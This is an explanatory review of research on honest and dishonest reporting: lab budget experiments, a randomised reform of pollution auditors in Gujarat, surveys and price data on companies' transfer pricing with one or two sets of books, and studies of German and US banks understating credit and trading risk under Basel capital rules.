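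Standard theory predicts that in this situation the manufacturer's message will bear no relation to its true forecast and the supplier will ignore the message, as *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) explains. But when Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) ran the experiment in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, participants cooperated even though they had no chance to build a reputation and no complex contract to keep them honest. Özer and colleagues attributed the cooperation to trust. *Network Trust and Trust Behaviors Among Executives in Supply Chain Interactions* (Choi, Özer and Zheng, 2018) reports a forecast-sharing experiment with senior executives who had worked for 17 years on average.

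The original forecast-sharing experiment doesn't isolate the effect that Fisher and colleagues found, because the manufacturer loses nothing by exaggerating the forecast. It does show that an honest report in a laboratory is weak evidence that a second use of the report made it honest. The budget experiments are more informative because they compared people whose budgets were of the same kind but were used differently.

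*Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting* (Church, Hannan and Kuang, 2012) examines when managers become less honest in their budget requests. Participants playing division managers knew their production costs and asked headquarters for money to cover them. Headquarters knew only the range of possible costs, approved any request within it and never learned the actual costs, so a manager could exaggerate without risk. In earlier experiments with the same basic arrangement, managers had often asked for less than the maximum.

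Church and colleagues let some managers keep all the excess money and had others share it with an assistant. Managers who shared it were less honest, even though the same request would have made them the most money in either case. Whether the assistant knew about the exaggeration made no difference. In a second experiment, all managers shared the money. Those who learned that their assistant preferred honest reporting were more honest than those who learned that their assistant preferred the money or who didn't know their assistant's preference.

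Church and colleagues' explanation is that people find a lie easier to justify when it also benefits someone else. Misreporting at a company usually benefits colleagues or shareholders as well as the person who misreports, so people at work may lie more readily than participants who lie only for themselves.

Sprinkle and Williamson cite laboratory experiments in which people misrepresented private information for gains of about 25 cents. Experiments with such small stakes can't show how much work people would put into a deception worth millions, or whether the risk of losing a career would stop them.

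They also show little about the difficulty and risk of separation, which determine how much protection reliance can give. In Church and colleagues' experiment, the manager simply knew the true cost and could report a different one without a second ledger, altered software or help from colleagues. Doing so left no records for an investigator to find. The experiment therefore can't measure how difficult or risky separation would be elsewhere, or show whether an owner would accept that difficulty and risk.

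The main advantage of laboratory experiments is that researchers can decide who faces which incentives. Sprinkle and Williamson point out that organisations normally choose their own accounting practices, which makes the effects of those practices hard to identify from company records. For example, a company that uses budgets to allocate resources may have had unusually honest managers to begin with. A field experiment can avoid this problem with real stakes if a regulator lets researchers assign the rules at random.

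### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to such an experiment. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors were supposed to visit each factory three times a year and measure its pollution, but the factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could lose the client.

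Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The plants had strong reasons to want favourable readings, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten at least once in the year before the experiment.

Before the reform, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. Plants outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. To check the reports, Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

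The difference was especially clear for particles in boiler smoke. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of readings were within the legal limit and that 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59 percent of readings exceeded the limit and 19 percent fell in that range. They also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. Writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring, even when an accurate reading would have made the plant look better.

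Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56 percent of readings within the limits, while the auditors' reports implied 85 percent. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed compliance.

In the earlier threshold model, owners far above a limit reported honestly because a larger lie cost them more. The Gujarat reports don't fit that prediction well, because so few showed particle levels above the limit that many plants well over it must have passed as clean. An auditor who invents a reading does the same work whether the lie is large or small.

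The reform applied to a randomly chosen half of the plants and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

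In the terms of the earlier model, the reform reduced what auditors gained from a false reading and increased the penalty for one. It did not change the plants' need for accurate readings to run their equipment. The experiment therefore shows how much reporting can improve while that need stays the same, but not how much the need contributes to honesty.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the share of readings they reported as within the limits was 18 percentage points lower at plants covered by the reform. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings directly with the engineers'. The result was in the same direction but less certain because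 the sample was smaller.

The design can't separate the effects of the four parts, which probably depended on one another. Without the repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the higher fee and continued inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence of the bonus's own effect. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed at those plants then could also have caused the jump.

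The plants responded by polluting less, as the regulator wanted. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the readings) lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

But the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest report or to clean up.

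The size of the average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants that remained under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They cautioned that the results might weaken over time if the engineers who checked the auditors began to collude with them.

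## Surveys of firms: one set of books or two

In the budget experiments, researchers decided whether people worked with one budget or two. Companies make that choice themselves, and researchers have mostly had to survey them to find out what they chose. Many of these surveys concern *transfer prices*, the prices one part of a company charges another for goods or services.

### How a transfer price affects decisions and tax

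Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* (2004) explains the problem using the example of German-made engines for Ford cars assembled in Mexico. Germany taxed company profits more heavily than Mexico, so a low price for the engines would move taxable profit to Mexico and save tax. But it would also shrink the German division's profit and its managers' bonuses, so the managers might put less effort into exporting engines.

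Most countries' tax rules require a transfer price to be an *arm's-length price*, meaning one that unrelated companies would have agreed on. This price has no single true value that an inspector could measure, and accepted methods of estimating it give different answers, so a company often has a range of prices that it can defend.

Suppose a company's Irish plant makes a component for $10 and pays 20 percent tax on its profit. A sales division in a country with a 40 percent tax rate builds the component into a finished product. After its other costs, the division can earn $30 from each of 1,000 customers and $15 from each of another 1,000. The company can defend any transfer price from $10 to $20.

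If the division serves all 2,000 customers, raising the price from $10 to $20 moves $20,000 of profit to Ireland and saves $4,000 in tax. But at $20 the division loses $5 on each customer in the second group, so its managers turn them away. The company would have made $5 on each of those customers, because the component costs only $10 to make. Losing them costs $5,000, which is more than the tax saving.

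| Price for tax | Price managers act on | Units sold | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 2,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| $20 | $20 | 1,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Just under $15 | Just under $15 | 2,000 | About $8,000 | About $17,000 |
| $20 | $12 | 2,000 | $6,000 | $19,000 |

With a single price, the company does best by setting it just under $15, the highest price at which the division still serves everyone. The managers' reliance on the price keeps it below $20 but doesn't bring it down to $10. With two prices, the company gets the full tax saving without losing any customers.

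### The theory of one price and two

The $12 in the last row comes from a formula in Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein (2003), in *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing*. They assume that the company judges each division on its profit after tax. If *c* is the production cost, *t* the supplier's tax rate and *P* the most favourable price the company can defend, the best internal price is

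(1 − *t*)*c* + *tP*.

In the example, the internal price is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $20 = $12. The component costs $10 to make, and reporting a $20 price for it creates $10 of taxable profit in Ireland, on which the company pays $2 in tax. The managers should take both costs into account. A well-known textbook rule, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in 1956, would have set the internal price at $10 and left out the tax.

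The right internal price also depends on how the company judges its managers. If it judges them on profit before tax, they ignore the $8 of tax that the division saves by deducting the $20, so the internal price has to reflect that saving. Baldenius and colleagues' formula for this case gives $6.67, which is below the cost of production.

A company that uses only one price gives up some profit, as the table shows. Baldenius and colleagues find that the loss grows with both the difference in tax rates and the highest defensible price, and that each increases the other's effect. The tax saved on a unit is the difference in rates multiplied by the amount by which the price exceeds cost, so doubling both quadruples the saving. Companies that trade between countries with very different tax rates, and sell components whose value is hard to establish, therefore have the most to gain from a second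 price.

The two prices can still depend on each other. In the formula, raising the tax price from $20 to $25 raises the internal price from $12 to $13. Hyde and Choe (2005), in *Keeping Two Sets of Books*, find that the best tax price and the best internal price are independent if governments divide up a multinational's taxable income by formula. If governments tax each subsidiary separately, a higher penalty for departing from the arm's-length rule lowers both prices. A higher production cost lowers the tax price and raises the internal one.

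Nielsen (2014), in *Transfer Pricing*, adds a cost for having to defend a gap between the two prices to the tax authorities. The cost per unit is *u*/2 times the square of the gap, the same form as the cost of separation in the illustrative bank model. The best gap is then the difference in tax rates divided by *u*. If the rates differ by 20 percentage points and *u* is 0.02, the company keeps its prices $10 apart. Doubling *u* halves the gap to $5.

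Nielsen also analyses a proposal by Desai and Dharmapala (2011) that resembles a use test. Tax authorities would accept a transfer price if the company also used it internally for other significant purposes. Nielsen finds that tax would still influence the price. In the worked example, the company would choose a price just under $15 and could truthfully show that its managers acted on it.

A company can also change the evidence that supports its tax price. If the Irish plant sells the same component to outside customers, the price they pay can serve as the arm's-length price. Baldenius and colleagues consider a plant with limited capacity that must give its sister division a discount. The division orders more, so the plant raises its outside price to ration what is left. The higher outside price then moves more taxable profit to the low-tax country. This is a real response, because outside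 customers pay the higher price.

### Why two prices can be lawful

The law does not generally require the internal price to match the tax price. Stefan Reichelstein, one of the economists behind the $12 formula, told Stanford GSB that he favoured separate prices as a management aid, not as a way around tax law.

Two lawful prices can differ because they measure different things. The tax price estimates the price unrelated companies would have agreed on, while the internal price shows managers what one more unit of the product costs the company. Finding the $12 price in the company's files would therefore not prove that the $20 price was false. In the earlier example, however, the shopkeeper's two records are supposed to show the same sales, so at least one must be wrong.

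Keeping two sets of books is therefore not misreporting in itself. A company would misreport if it invented production costs or comparable sales to justify its tax price. Reporting different prices for the same transaction to two governments is harder to defend because both ask for the arm's-length price, although they may define it differently. Diller, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) analyse this practice with game theory.

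### What companies say they do

In a 1982 study that Nielsen cites, 89 percent of US multinationals used the same transfer price for internal and external purposes. In 1999, the finance magazine CFO reported a survey by the consultancy AnswerThink that seemed to show the opposite. In a select group of companies with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, 77 percent used separate reporting systems for internal pricing. In 2003, according to Nielsen, a survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that over 80 percent of parent companies used a single set of prices.

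Excluding the select group, which AnswerThink had chosen as an example of "best practices", removes most of this conflict. Only about 25 percent of the other large companies had separate systems. The remaining 75 percent or so is fairly close to the shares of firms using a single price in the other two surveys.

The questions also differed. AnswerThink asked about separate reporting systems, which need not contain different transfer prices. Microsoft, one of the companies CFO describes, had built an internal system that differed from its official accounts mainly in how it allocated overheads and research costs. Later researchers described the 77 percent as companies with two sets of books, or with different transfer prices for the two purposes. That may be true of many of them, but it is a stronger claim than CFO printed.

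Both firms behind the later surveys also had a view on the subject. AnswerThink published advice on adding a separate system for managers. Ernst & Young argued in its report that aligning tax prices with management's view of the business made them easier to defend.

The reasons companies give are more useful than the percentages. According to Baldenius and colleagues, companies with one set of prices want simplicity and fear that a second set could become evidence in a tax dispute. Ernst & Young warned that many countries' tax authorities start from the management accounts and look closely at any differences. A controller at Case, a maker of farm and construction equipment, told CFO magazine that two systems cost a lot more to run. He also wanted managers to deal with real changes in profit when exchange rates or costs moved.

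Only the last of these reasons is about needing a good number for decisions. The others are about the drawbacks of keeping two sets of books, including the evidence it leaves. If fear of leaving evidence discourages companies from keeping two sets even when it is lawful, it probably also discourages some from doing so unlawfully, though a company that has already decided to deceive may just hide its second set better.

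A company's use of a single price also doesn't show that the price suits the business. When Stanford GSB described the practice in 2004, most companies had one set of prices and chose them mainly to reduce tax. Their managers had to work with those prices, much as the managers in the example had to work with $15.

Strict enforcement can push companies towards keeping two sets of prices. CFO reported that closer attention from tax authorities had made companies more cautious about the prices they used for tax, which then suited the business less well. This helped to popularise a second set of prices for managers. AnswerThink advised companies with two systems to feed both from the same data and use the same definitions. Sharing data lets an auditor trace how the two figures came to differ.

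Competition may be another reason to keep one price. Dürr and Göx (2011), in *Strategic Incentives for Keeping One Set of Books in International Transfer Pricing*, studied two multinationals that compete on price and found that both can gain from using the tax price internally. This is probably because a high internal price commits each sales division to charging customers more, which lets its rival do the same. They predict that single prices will be most common where a few companies sell similar products.

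### How far to trust the answers

Two later surveys give more evidence about companies' aims than about whether they keep one set of transfer prices or two. In *Transfer Pricing*, Klassen, Lisowsky and Mescall surveyed 219 tax directors of multinationals. More companies judged their transfer pricing by whether it complied with the rules than by how much tax it saved.

Tax directors might be reluctant to admit that they aim to minimise tax, so Klassen and colleagues compared their answers with the tax rates that their companies reported. Companies that focused on reducing cash taxes had effective tax rates about 3.7 percentage points lower. Those that focused on compliance had rates 5.4 points higher than companies that claimed neither goal. The answers therefore contained real information about the companies' aims. However, they could not show whether any particular price was false, and a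 company's tax rate depends on much more than its transfer prices.

For a doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays on Tax Planning and Transfer Pricing*, Quinkler (2019) surveyed companies about their use of information technology. Among companies whose tax and management aims conflicted, those that used IT intensively were more profitable, had lower effective tax rates and faced less tax risk. Better software may reduce the cost of tracking the two aims separately. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies are better at both software and tax, although Quinkler used statistical methods intended to address this problem.

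Confidential surveys are a reasonable way to learn about lawful practices and the reasons for them, but they are poor at finding concealed second records, since a company that hides these from the tax authorities has little reason to mention them in a questionnaire. The person answering may also not know about them, because a tax director can describe the price on the tax return without knowing which figure a factory manager uses.

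A survey of budgeting shows that the answer can also change during the year. Arnold and Artz (2019), in *The use of a single budget or separate budgets for planning*, asked management accounting executives why most companies use a single budget both to plan operations and to judge performance. They found evidence that companies weigh the drawbacks of a single budget against its credibility, because people find their performance targets less credible when the targets depart from the plan. Credibility may also help explain why subordinates were more cooperative under a single budget in *Using negotiated budgets for planning and performance evaluation*.

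Arnold and Artz also found that companies that start the year with one budget often end it with two, because they adjust it differently for each purpose. For example, a company might plan to sell 1,000 units and give its sales managers the same target. When a competitor cuts its prices in June, the company lowers its purchasing plan to 900 units but leaves the target at 1,000 to keep pressure on the managers. If asked in January, the company would truthfully have said it had one budget. A supervisor who checks a shared measurement only when a company adopts it could miss a similar split later.

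### Prices that follow taxes and customs duties

Records of actual prices avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys. Reviewing research on transfer price manipulation, Eden (2012) concluded that the clearest evidence came from the prices of individual transactions within US multinationals and from Chinese tax data on individual firms. Studies using such data look for prices that change with tax rates in the direction that saves the company money.

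Kohlhase and Wielhouwer (2023), in *Tax and tariff planning through transfer prices*, had unusually detailed data on the confidential prices of one large multinational based in Germany. They compared its internal prices with those it charged outsiders, and examined how each responded to income tax and tariffs. To set an internal price, head office calculated a unit cost for the product using information from the business units, and then added a markup. The business units could adjust the price for each trade.

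*How multinationals tax and tariff planning can be more effective* reports signs of planning in all three parts of the price. The unit costs reflected tariffs, even though a unit cost looks like a plain accounting fact. Head office's markups reflected income tax. The business units' adjustments reduced both income tax and tariffs, and saved more tax than the markups did. The units' pay schemes did not explicitly reward this, but the units had better information because they set their adjustments when they knew the details of each trade.

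The company did less tax planning in competitive markets than in markets it led, where it could keep its prices stable. Kohlhase and Wielhouwer suggest that competition left it less room to let tax influence prices. This is among the better evidence for the argument behind the use test, since a bad price probably costs more where customers can easily go elsewhere. But it comes from a single company, and even in competitive markets the business units adjusted prices to save tax.

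Enforcement also appears to matter. Quinkler found that trade within US multinationals responded less to tax rates when countries had stricter transfer pricing rules. Quinkler measured trade volume, so the study doesn't show directly how much prices changed.

Import duties complicate the choice of price because customs authorities charge them on the declared value of the goods. In the earlier example, raising the component's price from $10 to $20 saved $2 of income tax per unit. Before any tax relief on the duty itself, the increase would add $1 of duty at a 10 percent rate, halving the saving, and $4 at a 40 percent rate, making the lower price more attractive. The importing country's income tax authority therefore worries that the price is too high, while its customs authority worries that it is too low.

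These opposing incentives don't necessarily lead to an accurate figure, as with the manager whose budget determined both a bonus and a share of resources. If the duty in the example were 20 percent, the effects of the two taxes would roughly cancel out.

Blouin, Robinson and Seidman (*Conflicting Transfer Pricing Incentives and the Role of Coordination*, 2018) studied US multinationals that could not minimise both income tax and customs duties with a single transfer price. They found that these companies set different prices depending on whether the income tax and customs authorities coordinated enforcement, and on whether their own tax and customs staff worked together. They suggest that governments could collect more in total by coordinating, and that companies could pay less if their tax and customs staff did so.

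Tax and customs matters may be poorly coordinated both in government and within firms. According to Financier Worldwide's *When tariffs and transfer pricing collide*, the US tax and customs agencies "lack meaningful coordination" even though they examine the same import prices. In the company Kohlhase and Wielhouwer studied, head office dealt with tax disputes, and its markups reflected the risk of such disputes. The business units dealt with customs disputes, and their adjustments reflected the risk of conflict with customs.

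## Loan records: banks whose risk estimates set their capital requirements

A probability of default is easier to check than a transfer price, because researchers can later see whether borrowers defaulted. Bank records also cover hundreds of thousands of loans, so they can detect a bias too small for an inspector to notice in any one file.

### From a probability of default to a capital requirement

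Under Basel II, a bank using the IRB approach puts its estimated probability of default into a formula set by the regulators. They designed the formula to cover losses in a year so bad that it comes about once in a thousand. Take a loan to a company with an estimated probability of default of 0.38 percent, and no collateral behind it:

1. The formula converts 0.38 percent into a default rate for the bad year, about 8.3 percent.
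2. It subtracts the original 0.38 percent, since a bank should cover ordinary losses in other ways, such as through the interest it charges. That leaves about 7.9 percent.
3. It assumes that the bank loses 45 percent of a loan in default, which gives a loss of about 3.6 percent of the amount lent.
4. An adjustment for a loan with two and a half years to run, and a general increase of 6 percent, bring the requirement to about 5.2 percent. A €1 million loan therefore needs about €52,000 of capital.

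The first step uses the equation

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*PD*) + √*R* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)],

where *PD* is the bank's estimate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *R* is the assumed correlation between borrowers' fortunes, about 0.22 here.

A given increase in estimated risk raises the capital requirement most for the safest borrowers. Raising an estimate from 0.06 to 0.53 percent increases the capital required for a €100 loan from €1.90 to €6.10. The same 0.47-percentage-point increase from 5 percent adds only about 40 cents. A bank can therefore save a lot of capital by slightly lowering estimates that are already low.

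### Germany's gradual switch

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied what happened when German banks began to use this formula in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own estimates. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, taking up to five years, because supervisors had to approve the models behind each portfolio. A bank had to move a whole portfolio at once and couldn't take individual loans out again.

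Until a portfolio moved, its loans kept fixed risk weights, such as 100 percent for unsecured lending to a company. But the bank still reported a probability of default for each borrower. So for several years, the same banks' estimates set their capital requirements for some loans ("approved loans" below) but not for others ("waiting loans").

The averages for 2008 to 2012 already point to a bias:

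| | Approved loans | Waiting loans |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported the approved loans as safer, yet more of them defaulted. The estimates for waiting loans were slightly too high.

Comparing averages could be misleading if the two groups contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had both an approved loan from one bank and a waiting loan from another. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. Under typical German loan contracts, a default on one loan counts as a default on all, so the two estimates should have been similar. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that set capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the estimates for waiting loans. The 22 percent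 figure also allows for differences between the banks in each year. Correcting a gap of this size would raise the capital requirement for a typical company by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

Behn and colleagues separately compared the reported estimates with actual defaults. They sorted the approved loans by reported risk into four groups with equal numbers of loans, and calculated how much capital the unsecured lending would have required if banks had reported the true default rates.

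| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, from actual defaults | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

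The total is €34.7 billion, or 76 percent more than the banks had to hold against this lending.

That figure probably overstates the effect of deliberate misreporting. Estimates contain random error, so sorting loans by estimated risk puts borrowers whose risk the bank happened to underestimate into the safest group. Defaults there would exceed the estimates even if every bank were honest. But random error would also put overestimated borrowers into the riskiest group, so defaults there should fall below the estimates. They were 1.2 times the estimates, so random error can't explain the whole shortfall. The comparison of two banks lending to the same company is better evidence of a bias, though it implies a smaller one.

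### Risk in the price but not in the report

Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, banks charged interest rates 1 to 2 percentage points higher on approved loans. If the banks had believed their lower risk estimates, they should have charged less for these loans, which also needed less capital. The higher rates suggest that the banks priced loans using a separate view of risk that they left out of their reports.

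The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the evidence on risk estimates. Behn and colleagues had no direct data on rates, so they inferred them from changes in loan balances and each company's total interest payments. Their comparison of rates on loans to the same company has 1,677 observations, while the same comparison for risk estimates has 50,798. Rates also depend on bargaining and on loan terms that the researchers could only partly account for.

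Supervisors could not have made even this comparison, because they did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Those rates were the best available evidence of what the banks believed, but the banks did not have to report them.

### How the bias entered

The simplest way for a bank to save capital would have been to lower a borrower's risk estimate as soon as it began to affect the capital requirement. Behn and colleagues looked for such cuts among borrowers whose loans switched from waiting to approved, and found no significant change. In the comparison with the most controls, the estimates rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. A fall of 22 percent would have been easy to detect.

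The bias appeared in new lending instead. Among approved loans, risk estimates understated defaults by more for loans granted in the year after Basel II took effect than for those granted in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Waiting loans showed no significant difference of this kind.

Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less willing to record unfavourable information. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some of the model's inputs, such as the quality of a company's managers, required judgement. A loan officer with doubts about the managers could leave those doubts out of the rating and still charge the company a higher interest rate.

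In that case separation would have taken very little effort, since the bank needed no second model or set of records. Cutting the estimate for an existing borrower would have been riskier, because a supervisor could compare the old figure with the new one, and there is less to compare for a new loan.

The understatement was also larger where banks had more to gain:

- Estimates that set capital were about 30 percent lower for companies of below-average risk, where the formula is steepest, and about 12 percent lower for riskier ones.
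- Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same company in the same year, as Colliard's model predicts. Each percentage point on a bank's capital ratio went with an estimate about 2 percent higher.
- Banks that depended more on lending for their income reported lower estimates than banks with large trading or fee businesses.

Larger banks reported somewhat higher estimates than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their requirements.

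The evidence on whether discretion led banks to understate risk more is mixed. Some banks estimated only the probability of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Banks with this wider discretion had lower risk weights and higher losses, which suggests that discretion made the understatement worse. But they understated the probability of default by more than the other banks only in 2008. From 2010, the banks with less discretion understated it by more, possibly because they had no other estimate to adjust. Most of these differences became statistically insignificant when Behn and colleagues applied their strictest controls.

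### Innocent explanations

A recession is unlikely to explain the gap between approved and waiting loans. The data begin in 2008, and a recession can make honest forecasts look optimistic, but it would have affected both groups. The gap also persisted through the recovery, in every year to 2012.

Weak models are also an unlikely cause. Supervisors approved the better models first, and these did better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't, so they should have produced more accurate estimates.

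Banks may have been unusually careful with loans whose risk models were awaiting approval, because they wanted supervisors to approve the models. If they overestimated the risk of these loans, that would widen the gap between two banks' estimates for the same company, but it would not explain why estimates for loans under approved models fell short of actual defaults.

The winner's curse is another possible explanation, and it is harder to dismiss. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 percent, and the true chance is 0.5 percent. When capital requirements depend on these estimates, the first bank needs the least capital and can offer the cheapest loan. It wins the business, and its 0.3 percent estimate goes into the records. This would bias the estimates for new loans but not existing ones, which matches the German data.

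Behn and colleagues accept that they can't rule out innocent optimism by the banks. Their main evidence against it is that approved loans carried higher interest rates, whereas a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less. That evidence comes from a small sample, so some of the bias may well have been innocent. They also say that they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud.

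### What this implies for the use test

Behn and colleagues do not discuss the use test, so its connection to their results is an inference. They do report that the German banks had to meet the three-year requirement for internal use. The approved estimates therefore came from models with a record of operational use, but still understated defaults.

Reliance may still have limited the bias. To test this, researchers would need to compare approved models that banks relied on heavily with approved models they hardly used, but the German data do not measure reliance.

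The waiting loans give the use test some support. Banks were presumably using many of the risk estimates for these loans too, and the estimates, which did not affect capital requirements, were close to the truth or a little high. Relying on its estimates may be enough to keep a bank reasonably accurate when it gains nothing by distorting them.

### Banks that share a loan

Large companies often borrow from several banks through a single *syndicated loan*. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that banks in the same syndicate gave to US regulators. An earlier version, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), gives detailed figures for fifteen banks between 2010 and 2013.

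For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's risk estimate was from the median in the syndicate. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median and another's 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default 0.07 points lower. The pattern also held as an individual bank's capital changed over time, so lasting differences in banks' appetite for risk do not fully explain it. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

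A bank whose estimate is below the median, however, may be accurate while the others are too cautious. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital, although they may have been preparing models that would suit them later.

The results on loan prices bear more directly on the use test. For eight banks that had arranged enough loans themselves, Plosser and Santos compared the reported risk estimates with the interest charged. Banks with less capital charged more for each unit of reported risk, and their estimates explained less of the variation in their prices. These banks had the strongest reason to understate risk, and they seemed to rely less on the reported figures when setting prices. Eight banks are too few to be confident of this, but it matches the German evidence.

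Behn and colleagues expected misreporting to be worst for safe borrowers, because a small cut to their risk estimates saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected a larger bias for risky borrowers, because a bank has to cut those estimates further to save the same amount. Both found what they expected. The results are compatible because one study measured proportions and the other percentage points. A 20 percent cut is 0.1 points on an estimate of 0.5 percent and a full point on an estimate of 5 percent. But if the same formula can be used to predict either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence of a motive. Both studies also found a link between misreporting and low capital, which is more convincing evidence.

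### Checking forecasts against trading losses

Forecasts of trading losses are quicker to check than loan estimates. A bank's *value-at-risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and regulators use it to set the bank's capital requirements for trading. If a bank reports this figure honestly and accurately, its losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky its trading is, because a riskier bank should report a higher figure.

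Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks exceeded their forecasts an average of 0.54 times a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its forecast 1.17 more times in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, using some simplifying assumptions, that such a bank was understating its risk by about 20 percent. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with exceeding the forecast 4.35 more times.

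The comparison controls for market turmoil that affected all banks in the same quarter. It is less able to rule out that some banks were simply unprepared for the crisis, and so both lost equity and made bad forecasts.

To address this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the penalties. Regulators multiply a bank's value-at-risk by three to calculate its capital requirement. Once a bank has five breaches in a year, the multiplier starts to rise, reaching four at ten breaches, and the bank faces closer scrutiny. A bank just below five breaches has a strong reason to report cautiously, while one already above five has less to lose from another. Banks heading for five or more breaches averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks below that range.

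This part of the study deserves less weight because it includes only 24 observations in the higher range, and because a bank with a bad model would tend to end up there and keep making bad forecasts.

Between 2002 and 2006, banks' losses exceeded their forecasts only 0.09 times a quarter on average, far less often than expected if the forecasts were accurate. Calm markets probably contributed, but Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may also have overstated their risk to avoid penalties. The penalties may therefore have led banks to report too much risk rather than too little when capital was easier to obtain.

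A bank can lower its reported risk without entering false data, for example through its choice of how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that these choices produced systematic differences in reported risk, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods.

Regulators still impose the penalty for breaches. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital after the market turbulence of spring 2025.

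### How supervisors responded

For loans, supervisors have mostly added outside checks and limits instead of asking banks to rely more on their own estimates. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that, according to Behn and colleagues, involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports a French supervisor's view that this review and later repairs to the models have already dealt with the variation in banks' risk weights. Less variation would be an improvement, but banks whose estimates agree more closely could all still be too optimistic.

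The Basel Committee also restricted which loans banks may model. Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling* reports that in 2016 the committee proposed banning the IRB approach for shareholdings and for loans to other banks and to companies with assets above €50 billion. The milder final agreement, in 2017, lets banks estimate the probability that a large company or another bank will default, but not how much they would lose if it did. For shares, banks must use standard risk weights.

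The same agreement raised the minimum probability of default a bank may use for a company from 0.03 to 0.05 percent. This would have made little difference to the safest group of German loans, where banks reported an average probability of default of 0.06 percent but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted.

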